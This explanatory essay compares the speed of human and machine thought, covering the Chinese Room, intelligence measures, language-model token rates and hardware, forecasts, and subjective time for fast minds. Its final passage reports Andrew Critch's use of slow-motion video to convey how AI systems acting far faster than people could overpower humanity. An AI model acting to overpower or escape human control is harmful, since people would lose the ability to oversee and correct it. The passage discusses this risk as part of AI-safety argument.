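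How fast a mind must be also depends on what it is doing. In the live video games, a good decision was worthless if it came too late, but a theorem stays true however long it takes to prove. Dennett's slow machine could not cross a road, but it could eventually write the same proof as its twin, and it seems odd to say that only the twin had thought about the theorem. So Dennett's example is more convincing as an account of practical ability than as a test of whether something thinks.

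The philosopher John Searle rejected the argument for a different reason. According to Dennett, Searle held that the ability to control a body is irrelevant to having a mind, because a robot that coped perfectly well in the world "might be a total zombie", with no conscious experience. Dennett replied that, if so, nobody could investigate from the outside whether anything else had a mind. Their disagreement is about consciousness, and changing the robot's speed would not settle it.

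### The Chinese Room and the luminous room

Searle's best-known argument involves a process that would be extraordinarily slow. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he answers them by following the rules, which identify symbols only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program, since a computer also only manipulates symbols.

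A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still not know what the symbols meant. Some critics respond that this would create a second mind in the same head, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains.

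If the rule book in the story is a modern language model, a reply would take far longer than people imagine when they picture someone shuffling cards in a room. A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 14 billion additions and multiplications to produce a token. A person doing one per second without rest would need about 440 years for each token, and almost 6,000 years for a ten-word reply.

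The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argue in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) that such pictures can mislead. They imagine a critic of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves cannot be light.

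The critic is wrong because the moving magnet does produce waves of the same basic kind as light. They are far too long and weak for human eyes to detect because the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15. The Churchlands think Searle makes the same mistake when he infers from a room that seems to contain no understanding that symbol manipulation can never produce any.

This is a more modest claim than Dennett's. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, and they do not say that it would if someone worked faster. They object that he treats how the room seems as proof of a general principle about programs. In their account, Searle himself insists that speed is irrelevant, because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. If he is right about that, people who find it absurd that the room could understand should check whether its slowness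 makes it seem so.

Searle replied that the two rooms are not alike. Physics explains how moving charges cause light, but symbols considered apart from any machine have no physical effects. A computer does have physical effects, but the view he was attacking holds that only the program matters, not the hardware. He also pointed out that the same symbols could stand for chess moves or share prices instead of Chinese words, so the symbols alone don't determine a single meaning.

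The reply identifies a real difference between light and programs, but it does not make the intuition about the room more reliable. Searle regards it as a logical truth that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning, while the Churchlands think he needs to prove it. Making the room faster would not settle that dispute.

### Measuring intelligence with and without a clock

Computer scientists have had to decide whether to count speed when defining intelligence mathematically. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any task that a program could generate, from guessing the next number in a pattern to playing chess. At each step the agent, the system they are measuring, chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its score is

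Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all environments.

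The formula doesn't measure how long the agent takes to choose. Each environment waits for the next action, as the games did in the paused-clock test, so an agent that needs a century per move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a millisecond. The highest score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had defined earlier. No computer can run AIXI because it would need unlimited computation.

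Legg and Hutter considered adding a limit on computational resources to their definition of intelligence but decided against it. They argued that if such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them, so the definition need not mention them. They also argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computation. The first argument is weaker than it looks because, although limits on computation restrict which agents anyone can build, the formula assumes that the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so it can't capture the harm of acting late.

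*Measuring Universal Intelligence*, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe (2010), proposes a related test that takes real time into account. The test is designed to suit both very slow and very fast systems and to let an examiner stop it at any time. The agent interacts with each environment for a limited period of real time, and its score depends on its average reward in that period. The measure of an environment's complexity includes both the length of its program and the time the program takes to run.

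Suppose one of ten buttons gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. Two agents try the buttons in turn until they find the right one, then keep pressing it. On average they waste 4.5 presses. If one agent presses once a second and the other ten times a second, their results are:

| | One press a second | Ten presses a second |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward over 20 presses | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Average reward over 20 seconds | 0.78 | 0.98 |

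The faster agent does better in 20 seconds because it has more presses left after it has found the right button. If both agents pressed buttons at random, each would average 0.1 at any speed. Average reward over a fixed time therefore rises with speed when an agent uses the speed to learn, but not when it only repeats useless actions faster, which fits Vinge's doubts about the dog.

Which measure is better depends on what it is used for. Someone comparing two methods of reasoning may want to ignore speed, so that a faster computer does not hide a worse method. But someone choosing a system to drive a car needs to know what it can do in the time available.

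### Reaction time and IQ

People who react faster tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing*, by Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon (2008), reviewed 172 studies with more than 53,000 participants. It found an average correlation of about −0.24 between intelligence and the time people took on simple tests of mental speed, including reaction-time tests. The correlation is negative because more intelligent people tended to take less time. It accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores, so speed on these tests is a poor guide to any one person's intelligence.

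The correlation also does not show that speeding up a person's brain would raise their intelligence. Good health or steady attention could improve both reaction times and test scores. Attention probably explains some of the link, because people's slowest reactions tend to predict their intelligence scores better than their fastest ones do. Many intelligence tests also have time limits, so they partly measure speed.

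An experiment that speeds people up is better evidence. In *Faster, but Not Smarter* (2018), Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues gave people nicotine, which made them process information somewhat faster but did not raise their scores on an intelligence test. The effect on speed was small and brief, so the result cannot rule out a benefit from a much larger change.

Speeding up every step of a person's thinking by the same factor would be like giving them more time. They would finish more of a timed test, and might solve a few harder problems they had given up on. But the studies of reaction time compare different people, whose brains differ in many ways besides speed, so they cannot show how large this gain would be.

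### Are all thinkers the same apart from speed and memory?

The physicist David Deutsch gives speed a much larger role. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything anyone can explain. The idea resembles the result that a universal computer can run any program another computer can, if it has enough time and memory. If minds are universal in a similar way, no machine could have thoughts that are permanently beyond human understanding. It could only think faster or hold more in memory, and people could use technology to do the same.

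Vinge's dog example is consistent with Deutsch's view, because Deutsch does not think that dogs are universal explainers. His view conflicts with Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence, which differs from people in more than speed.

Searle's room shows a gap between the two kinds of universality. With enough time and paper, a person can carry out the steps of any program, but may not understand what the program is doing. For example, someone running Deep Blue's search by hand, at one position a minute, would need about 68,000 years to do the work of a typical three-minute move, and might learn little about chess. Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that people can understand everything, not merely compute it. He bases it on people's ability to create new explanations. That ability has no known limit, but this is weaker support than a mathematical proof.

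Even if Deutsch is right about what minds can eventually do, minds can differ in knowledge and method at any given time. Adding the whole numbers from one to a million, at one a second, takes about eleven and a half days. A mind a thousand times faster would finish in about 17 minutes. An ordinary person who knows that the sum of the whole numbers from one to n is n(n + 1)/2 can do it on paper in a minute or so.

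Deutsch could reply that the fast mind might discover the formula or learn it from someone else, so the difference need not last. That is true of this formula, which a teacher can explain in a few minutes. But other methods took many people centuries to find, and a mind that lacked them would have to discover them itself or wait for someone to share them. Until then, it could be much faster than a mind that had them and still be worse at the task.

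## How much faster than brains are computers and AI models?

Estimates of how much faster machines could think than people range from a few times to many millions of times. The largest estimates compare the speed of a transistor, the tiny switch in a computer chip, with that of a neuron, a brain cell that signals other cells. Much smaller estimates come from timing AI models as they write. The estimates differ so much mainly because a chip's clock can tick tens of millions of times while a model produces one word.

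### Neurons and transistors

Neurons communicate by firing brief electrical pulses. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, reprints a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book with commonly cited speed figures. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second, ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange them optically at the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast.

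Slow signals also limit how large a brain can be. Bostrom calculates that if any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain would have to be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, or a ball about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

In a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. That figure is for a single neuron, and it applies to a whole mind only if the machine works through the same steps as a brain and does each step a million times faster.

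*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calculates that a machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand transistor switches in a row to do the work of one neural pulse. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. The calculation concerns what physics permits with 2025 hardware, and no existing AI works this way. It also covers only the information that a pulse carries. A real neuron must first combine its inputs, which determine whether it fires, and researchers do not agree on how many transistors it would take to imitate that process.

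### The hundred-step rule

People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds for each basic operation, so the brain must do these tasks in about a hundred steps in a row. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard drew this conclusion in 1982, and *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) sets out the argument. The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for such tasks and were far less general.

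A hundred steps can be enough only if a great many neurons work at the same time in each step. Feldman and colleagues illustrated this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can be seen facing two ways. When the view flips, the viewer's impression of every edge and corner changes together, in less than a second. Neurons are so slow that they could hardly revise the impressions one by one in that time. In the researchers' computer model, each impression is a separate unit that strengthens the units it fits with and weakens the ones it contradicts, so the whole network settles into one view of the cube or the other.

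The timing also limits communication between neurons. A neuron can pass on only a few bits of information in a few milliseconds, so Feldman and colleagues concluded that most of a brain's knowledge must be in its connections. The brain's roughly 100 billion neurons are too few for some simple methods. Each eye has more than a million cells that send signals to the brain, and about 500 billion straight lines could join pairs of these cells, so the brain cannot have a separate neuron for each line.

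Long chains of small steps therefore suit computers much better than brains. But a machine that copied the brain's method would have to do an enormous amount of work at each of its hundred steps. Feldman and colleagues accepted that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons, but they saw connections as the more serious problem. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, whereas a circuit on a conventional chip rarely fed more than about six.

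Like the brain, modern language models take relatively few steps in sequence but do a lot of work in parallel at each step. They process each token through a chain of about 200 large multiplications, each combining a huge quantity of numbers. If a multiplication takes 100 microseconds and a neural step takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is about 50 times faster per step. This figure is very rough because a multiplication and a neural step may do different amounts of work, but it is far below a million.

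### Where the milliseconds go

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil explains why matrix multiplication takes so long on a chip that runs more than a billion clock cycles a second. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350. With these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. The chip approaches its maximum throughput only on larger multiplications, which take at least 100 microseconds. That is why Erdil put the limit at about 50 tokens a second.

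An operator willing to waste most of the chip's capacity could generate tokens faster. Two hundred multiplications at 4.5 microseconds each take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. However, multiplications that small can run only a small network, unless the operator splits a large one across many chips.

Memory speed is a second limit, because the chip has to read all the model's parameters for every pass. Nvidia's H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, occupies 70 gigabytes, so reading them once takes about 21 milliseconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, a single chip could produce only about 48 tokens a second.

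The two limits are close by coincidence, and they have different remedies. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the reading time, though it might make the model's answers worse. It would not reduce the delays in starting each multiplication.

### Ways to go faster, and what they cost

Batching raises the chip's total output but leaves each user with at most 48 tokens a second. Dividing the model among eight chips helps a single user by cutting the reading time to 2.6 milliseconds, which would allow about 380 tokens a second if the chips did not also have to exchange results. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has multiplications large enough to divide among 576 chips in 72 machines. Steinhardt estimated that it would run at least 30 times faster that way than on one machine, and that communication between the chips would account for much of the shortfall from a 72-fold speedup.

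Steinhardt also gave a rule for trading throughput for speed. An operator who accepts a k-fold drop in throughput can raise serial speed by a factor of k². With k = 5, one copy of the model replaces 125 and writes 25 times faster than each of them did. The same chips then produce a fifth as many tokens, so each token costs five times as much. Steinhardt expected the rule to hold for speed increases of at least a hundredfold. It cannot hold indefinitely because the chips need time to exchange results.

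Developers can also design a model that uses only part of itself at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a Chinese model released in August 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. For a single request, the computer therefore has to read only about 3% of the model for each token. The saving shrinks in a large batch, because different requests use different parts. DeepSeek's service writes 78.1 tokens a second and charges $3.96 per million. At those rates, an hour of continuous writing produces about 210,000 words and costs $1.11, excluding the charge for text the model reads.

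Some companies build chips for fast output. Groq and Cerebras store a model's parameters on the same chip as the processors, which can read them much faster there than from separate memory chips. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, reports speeds of up to 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on Groq's hardware, and 2,100 to 2,500 for Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras's. Both models are small by current standards, with 31 billion and 70 billion parameters. On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a larger model needs many more of these chips.

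Larger models are slower on such hardware but still fast. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's chips to selected customers. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, with no loss of quality. That was 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in its "fast mode", which implies speeds of about 68 and 150 tokens a second.

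Other methods produce more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, the large model checks a draft of several tokens in one pass, and DeepSeek supplies an optional add-on of about 100 billion parameters for this. A diffusion model starts with a blank or scrambled version of a whole passage and revises many of its tokens in each pass. If it writes 200 tokens in 20 passes, it makes a tenth as many passes as an ordinary model. But tokens chosen in the same pass may not fit together, so using too few passes makes the text worse. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measured the diffusion model Mercury 2 at 939 tokens a second in its *Comparison of Models*.

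### How fast do people think?

Machine speed is easy to measure in tokens, but people do not think in tokens. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) compares very different activities by counting bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

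People take in information slowly too, so slow fingers do not explain the low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. People take in 13 bits a second when listening to a talk at 160 words a minute, and 28 to 45 when reading. Professional StarCraft play comes to 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister summarise the whole range as about 10 bits a second, and contrast it with the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses collect.

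The same calculation applies to a model's writing. If a token is three-quarters of a five-letter word, it carries about 3.75 bits. A model that writes 50 tokens a second therefore produces about 190 bits a second, 19 times as many as the typist.

Both numbers measure output, not the thinking behind it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the human rate as how much uncertainty about a task's result a person can remove each second. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. By this measure, a chess player who chooses among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, whether the choice takes a second or ten minutes. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in three minutes, and the move it then chose also amounted to about 5 bits.

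Steinhardt instead measured speed in words, and took human thought to run at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. The figure comes from research on inner speech and is close to estimates for reading (about 300) and for following sped-up speech (about 400). But people tend to think in fragments, and the figure includes only the words in them. In the same research, expanding the fragments into full sentences raised the rate to about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. A model that writes 97 tokens a second is therefore about 12 times as fast as a person counting only the fragments, but barely faster counting the full sentences.

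The comparison can also overstate models' speed, since models are often wordy and one of their words may accomplish less than a word of human thought. It also leaves out reading, where models have a much larger advantage because they can process many tokens in a single pass. DeepSeek's model accepts up to a million tokens of text, which would take a person reading 300 words a minute about 42 hours to read.

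Erdil prefers to compare amounts of computation. On one estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. The leading models of early 2024 probably needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so a computer as powerful as a brain could run them at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The models generated about 50 tokens a second, and Erdil concluded that they did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

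A commenter on Erdil's post objected that the estimate for the brain measures the arithmetic needed to imitate what goes on inside one, and that some other process might get the same results with far less. Erdil replied that the amount is still informative because the abilities of neural networks depend closely on how much computation they use. This argument holds for comparing two networks of the same kind, but it is weaker support for comparing a network with a brain, because nobody knows how much of a brain's activity its thinking requires.

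### A forecast for 2030

In 2023 Steinhardt used the 380-word figure to forecast how fast language models would be in 2030. For the forecast, Lev McKinney measured the speed of existing models by asking them to count from 1 to various numbers, and separated the time per token from the initial delay. In April 2023 GPT-4 wrote about 8 tokens a second, the same as the estimate for human thought, and the smaller GPT-3.5 wrote 27.

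Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was that AI models would run at five times human speed, because further increases would bring less and less practical benefit. He gave a 50% chance that the speed would fall between 0.5 and 20 times human speed, a wide range because larger models would run more slowly while better chips and software would speed them up. By the k² rule, an operator who paid five times as much for computation could make a model 25 times faster, raising a fivefold speed to 125 times human speed.

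Models had already passed the median by late 2026. The table converts their speeds in the same way, including two from LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which puts Claude Opus 5.5 at about 97 tokens a second and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at about 143:

| | Tokens a second | Multiple of human thought, at 380 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| Steinhardt's median for 2030 | 42 | 5 |
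| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 78 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 143 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 113 |
| Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras | 2,100–2,500 | 250–300 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq | up to 3,431 | 410 |

The multiples depend on how many tokens make a word. Steinhardt used four tokens for every three words but suspected two tokens per word might be more realistic. At two tokens per word, the DeepSeek and Claude models are 6 to 11 times as fast as human thought, which is still above the median forecast for 2030. Ultrafast is close to the speed Steinhardt thought an operator could get by paying more, although the forecast was for the more capable models of 2030, which could be larger and slower.

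### Finishing a task

Someone who wants a job done cares when it will be finished, and that depends on how many tokens the model writes as well as how fast it writes them. Suppose a person and Claude Opus 5.5 each write a 1,000-word essay. The essay itself is about 1,330 tokens, but the model may first write 10,000 tokens of working. The person might copy out an essay at 120 words a minute, which takes a little over eight minutes, or spend three hours composing one. The model's advantage is then:

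| | Model's time | Against eight minutes of copying | Against three hours of composing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working | 14 seconds | 36 times | 790 times |
| 10,000 tokens of working | 117 seconds | 4 times | 92 times |

The model writes at the same speed in every case. If the two essays are equally good, three hours is the fairer comparison, because the time spent copying doesn't include the human's thinking. If the model's essay is worse, there is no single answer, since the person could also have written a worse essay in less time.

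One of Erdil's commenters suggested comparing speeds only on tasks that both people and models can do, focusing on the hardest of these, and judged that language models were already 10 to 100 times faster than people by that standard in 2024. Another pointed out that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 lines an hour, which is at least a hundred times what an average programmer writes, but acknowledged that the models of the time could mostly write only routine code.

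Token speed is a poor guide to which model finishes a task first. In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked Celeris-1 and K2 Horizon fastest by tokens per second. In a later edition, the models that finished a whole task fastest were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Sol, all on their "low" settings, which limit how much reasoning a model writes out. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on high or maximum settings ranked highest for intelligence.

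A developer can therefore use a faster chip to deliver the same answer sooner or to let the model do more reasoning in the same time. If a model becomes ten times faster but writes ten times as much reasoning, its user waits just as long, though probably for a better answer.

### Must better thinking be slower?

Erdil argued in 2024 that AI systems trade speed against quality. A program could produce random tokens very quickly, but good ones require a larger network with more layers, which must run in sequence. Within Pythia, a family of open models that McKinney also timed, the smallest generated about 530 tokens a second and the largest, with about 170 times as many parameters, generated 30. GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5, but Erdil thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any task of real difficulty, because judging by raw speed would make a pocket calculator a faster thinker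 than either model.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett extended the argument to the future, expecting people to keep wanting models that solve larger and more complex problems and to accept slower answers in return, as most did when they chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. For the most complex and important work, Barnett guessed that developers would settle on systems within 10 to 100 times human speed. Some might even be slower than people if the quality of a decision mattered enough. Physics might allow both extremely fast minds and extremely large and capable ones, and Barnett thought customers would choose whichever was more useful.

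Barnett's opponent in the exchange thought this could not last. If AI eventually made the economy double every few weeks, companies would have to design and build physical things so quickly that the minds in charge would need to be far faster than people. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on such growth happening. When Barnett asked for a nearer-term prediction, the opponent said he expected customers to considerably prefer faster models in various applications, and to choose speed over quality in many of them.

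Developments since then give each side some support. Leading models now write roughly ten times as fast as GPT-4 did in April 2023 and are much more capable, so better models have not had to be slower than the ones they replaced. OpenAI also sees enough demand for speed to offer Ultrafast. But the fastest models on sale at any one time are still not the most capable, and developers have used much of the extra speed for longer reasoning. Every leading model in the table is within Barnett's range of 10 to 100 times human speed except DeepSeek's, which narrowly misses it. It is not yet clear whether speeds will stay in that range.

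Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that much higher speeds are possible. It starts with a demonstration in which a Llama model on Cerebras's hardware, generating 1,500 tokens a second, finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Branwen lists ten ways to cut that time and would not be surprised if together they reduced it to about 10 milliseconds, less time than many messages take to cross the internet.

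Some of the methods reduce the number of tokens. Developers could design a programming language in which a whole program takes a handful of tokens, or train a model to reason internally in a few passes instead of writing its reasoning out. Others make each pass shorter, for example by merging several layers into one wide layer, or by building one model's parameters permanently into a chip's circuits. Engineers could also run the chips at higher clock speeds while immersed in coolant. To recover some of the lost quality, ten copies could attempt the task in parallel, and another model could then pick the best result.

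Cutting the time from 1,500 milliseconds to 10 is a 150-fold speedup. Ten methods would achieve it if each cut the remaining time by about 40%, but the methods overlap. For example, a model that no longer writes out its reasoning gains little from a terser way of writing it. Several of the shortcuts would also probably make the answers worse. A mid-sized model could already do the task, so the estimate applies less well to problems that need the largest models and long reasoning.

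An engineer who works on AI chips made the most extreme proposal in a comment on Erdil's post. A GPU reuses the same circuits for different parts of a network. A machine with a separate multiplier for each of a network's 175 billion connections could do each layer's work almost at once, and the engineer estimated that it could think roughly a million times faster than a brain. It would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has.

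Erdil doubted that this would work for a network on the scale of a brain. A chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal travelling at the speed of light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. That would allow perhaps 300 times the speed of a brain, assuming a brain runs at 1,000 steps a second. The engineer replied that designers would divide the work among thousands of smaller chips, with each group handling one layer, so signals would rarely have to travel far. Erdil answered that the time per token would increase in much the same way, because each layer still can't start until the previous one finishes.

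Neither showed that such a machine would be worth building. The engineer thought it would not be worth building for most purposes, because the same silicon earns far more when many users share it at a lower speed. Branwen also doubted that anyone would ever need a complicated program within a few milliseconds.

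## How would the world seem to a faster mind?

A mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a person would get through minutes or hours of thinking in one second on the clock. Subjective time is time measured in this way, by how much thinking or experience a mind gets through.

### A teacup in slow motion

Bostrom's emulation that writes a thesis in an afternoon runs 10,000 times faster than a brain. In the passage that Milan reprints, Bostrom also imagines it watching a friend with an ordinary body drop a teacup. The cup would seem to glide towards the carpet for several hours, while the friend's face and body slowly reacted to dropping it. The emulation could order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup landed.

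"Several hours" is a slight overestimate. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like 75 minutes to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. It would have to fall almost six metres for the drop to last three subjective hours.

Other waits stretch in the same way:

| Speed-up factor | An eight-hour day | A one-metre fall | A network round trip of a tenth of a second |
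|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 hours | 23 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 11 months | 7½ minutes | 100 seconds |
| 10,000 | 9 years | 75 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 913 years | 5 days | 28 hours |

To a mind running at 50 times human speed, the delay on a call to another continent would seem longer than the delay we experience on a call to the Moon, which is just under three seconds. *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes life at a million times human speed. Light would travel 300 metres per subjective second, about as fast as a jet airliner, so live conversation would be possible only within one building. A connection that carries a gigabyte a second would deliver a kilobyte per subjective second, like an old modem. The essay predicts that fast minds would split into isolated cultures, much as distant peoples' languages and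 customs diverged when news travelled slowly in the centuries before the telegraph. It also predicts that they would lose interest in space travel because the journeys would seem endless.

Several commenters replied that a fast mind could wait. One said that a mind bored with watching a bullet cross the room could go to sleep for a few milliseconds. Others pointed out that a single society willing to make the journey would be enough to settle space. These replies deal with boredom, but two distant minds that sleep between messages still exchange no more messages a day than two that stay awake.

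A fast mind would also have trouble seeing the teacup. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, explains that the world looks dim and noisy to fast sensors. An eye that took 10,000 times as many pictures a second would get a ten-thousandth of the light for each one, and random variation in the light's arrival would spoil the picture. Moving would be frustrating too, because an arm that took a fifth of a second to respond would seem to take more than half an hour. Sandberg concludes that fast computation suits small systems with strong signals around them better than large systems with weak ones.

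### Small bodies and close neighbours

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society of fast minds. He assumes that engineers learn to make cheap brain emulations, or "ems", before other kinds of AI get halfway to human ability, and he uses standard physics and economics to predict how the ems would live.

A body is easy to control if its owner can react about as quickly as its parts naturally move. The small movable parts of a human body swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and human reactions take about as long. Smaller parts swing faster, so an em running at 1,000 times human speed would want a body about a thousandth as tall, or a millimetre or two. Gravity would seem weaker to it and wind stronger. It would take about 19 subjective seconds to fall its own height, while a person takes 0.6 seconds to fall theirs.

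Most of Hanson's ems would not need bodies, because they would work and relax in virtual reality, which can run as fast as they do. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom likewise suggests that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being tiny or virtual.

Even in virtual reality, ems would need to be physically near each other. Hanson calculates that they can meet comfortably when signals between them take less time than their reactions, which at 1,000 times human speed means within 15 kilometres. Light travels that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which would feel like a tenth of a second to the ems. The limit shrinks as speed rises, to 1.5 kilometres at 10,000 times human speed and 15 metres at a million times.

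Such minds would find conversation with people very slow. If a person took one minute to answer, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as almost 17 hours. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to talk mostly to one another.

### What speed costs, and who would pay for it

Hanson expects an em's running cost to be nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range. A brain does many slow operations at once, and a circuit is fast enough to simulate many neurons in turn. Doubling the em's speed then takes about twice as many circuits, each simulating half as many neurons. A neuron needs at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. *Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book, estimates that if simulating one firing takes 10,000 circuit cycles,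 cost could stay proportional to speed up to about a million times human speed, provided energy and cooling are cheap enough. Beyond some such point, cost rises faster than speed.

Very slow ems are also poor value. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that slowing an em down saves computation, but its memories still take up the same storage. Once storage is the main expense, halving the speed saves very little. Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest ems was a ten-billionth of human speed, so slow that an em running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

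Between these extremes, an hour of an em's thought costs the same at any speed. Even so, not every em would run at a million times human speed, because ems that fast would all have to crowd into the same few buildings to talk, and space in a city centre is expensive.

Running slowly has a different drawback, which is that a worker's skills go out of date. Hanson thinks an em economy might double every few weeks. *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog, argues that ems would fit a career of a century or more into one doubling, so that their early training stayed useful. Fitting a century into a month requires running at 1,200 times human speed. At about that speed, ems could still hold meetings across a city. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most ems to run within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, and to slow down gradually as their cities grow.

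Some jobs would call for other speeds. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson suggests that ems operating machines would match the machines' pace, and ems who often talked to people would run near human speed. Managers would run faster than their staff, partly to out-think rivals in negotiations and partly because one fast mind can do the work of several people who would otherwise have to meet constantly. A single very fast boss might fill a thousand management posts in one company. Workers might also sleep and take holidays at high speed to get back to work sooner. Because colleagues need to talk, speeds would cluster at a few standard levels, each about eight times as fast as the one below. Hanson expects these levels to become social classes, with the fastest at the top.

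Hanson's starting assumption now looks wrong, since language models have advanced a great deal without anybody emulating a human brain. His limits on distance still apply to any fast minds that want to hold a conversation, because those limits depend on the speed of light. But his predictions about careers, holidays and social class would hold only for minds much more like ours.

### People on a station platform

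Andrew Critch used slow-motion film to show how humans might look to a fast machine. During the about 12 years Critch spent explaining the dangers of AI to people inside and outside universities, they often asked for a story of how it could destroy humanity. When they heard one, they thought of a way to prevent that particular disaster and stopped worrying. *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* recommends showing them a crowded station platform in such extreme slow motion that the people hardly move. The viewer then imagines AI systems all over the world making decisions 10 million times faster than people for a year, while humans stand around like plants or rocks.

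The artist Adam Magyar shot the film from an arriving underground train at about 1,300 frames a second. According to Nautilus, the full version stretches about a dozen seconds into almost 11 minutes, a slowdown of about 54 times. At 10 million times, the same dozen seconds would last nearly four years. Critch's figure comes from comparing transistors with neurons, which greatly exaggerates how fast a machine thinks. The film's slowdown is more realistic, because leading models already write at roughly 10 to 100 times the speed of human thought. One commenter thought the argument mostly worked at 100 times.

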